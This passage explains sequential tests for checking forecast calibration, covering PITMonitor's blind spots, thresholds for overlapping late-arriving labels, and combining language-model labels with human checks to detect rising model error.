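PITMonitor cannot detect constant miscalibration. If a forecaster's 90% ranges have contained only 60% of the outcomes since the first day, the PIT values have an uneven but stable distribution, which the program treats as normal. The tests by Arnold and colleagues would reject such a forecaster. PITMonitor can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so someone has to compare the PIT values from before and after the change to see whether calibration got better or worse. A long stable history makes a later change harder to detect, and a change that goes unnoticed for long enough gradually becomes part of the history.

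Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that after an alarm of this kind, operators may have to suspend the old calibration guarantees and rebuild them for the new conditions. For the bottling monitor, the engineers would fit a new map using only outcomes from after the change. Until they have enough outcomes, they could stop displaying a probability or send all alarms to a person.

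### Late and scarce labels

All these tests need outcomes, which may arrive late. Suppose that each day a monitor states the probability of a fault within the next seven days. One fault can then settle the outcomes of seven reports at once, and a sceptic who simply multiplied the seven results would count the same evidence repeatedly.

Arnold and colleagues divide such reports into seven series, one for each day of the week, so that the reports within a series don't overlap. The sceptic bets on each series separately and averages the capital across the seven. This average is valid at a date fixed in advance, but the threshold of 20 no longer works for continuous checking. One of their solutions uses the highest capital each series has reached so far and multiplies the threshold by e × ln(h), where h is the number of series. For seven series, the threshold rises from 20 to about 106.

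Another solution is to assume the worst possible result for each open bet, which can be very conservative. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) deals with the same problem in forecasts for several periods ahead, and warns that this kind of adjustment can greatly reduce a test's power.

When labels are scarce rather than late, a language model can supply most of them and people can correct its average error. Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 reports with 90% confidence, and the language model labels 86% of them correct. People then check a random 50 of these reports. They label 41 correct, while the model labeled 44 correct, so the model overestimates the monitor's accuracy by 6 points and the corrected estimate is 80%. If the model and the people disagreed on five of the 50, the standard error of this estimate is about 4.5 points. It would be 5.4 points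 with the 50 human labels alone, so adding the model's 1,000 labels reduces the error about as much as adding 22 human labels would.

Zhang and colleagues build this correction into a test that engineers can check at any time. The test tracks a model's average loss, such as its error rate, and raises an alarm when there is enough evidence that the loss has risen by more than a chosen amount. In most of their experiments, they used one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per time step and capped the chance of a false alarm at 25%.

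In one test, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200, and its average loss exceeded the limit at step 280. The method, which uses model-made labels as well as human ones, raised an alarm at about step 500. A version that used only the human labels did so at about step 530. Model-made labels therefore shortened the delay, but detection was still slow, coming more than 200 steps after the loss exceeded the limit. In a separate comparison, a better labelling model brought the average alarm forward from step 509, with labels from a model with 3 billion parameters, to step 450, with labels from GPT-4.1. False alarms stayed below their limit throughout.

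Zhang and colleagues also tracked a squared loss equivalent to the Brier score, which can rise while a monitor remains perfectly calibrated. For example, if a monitor always states the current base rate and that rate rises from 2% to 10%, its Brier score rises from about 0.02 to 0.09. An alarm about the Brier score is therefore a reason to draw a new reliability diagram, but not by itself a reason to recalibrate.

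The same method can check calibration at a single confidence level. Engineers would apply it only to the reports stated at 90% confidence and count each wrong one as a loss of 1, so the average loss should be 10% if the monitor is calibrated. They would still need people to label a new random sample of those reports in every period.
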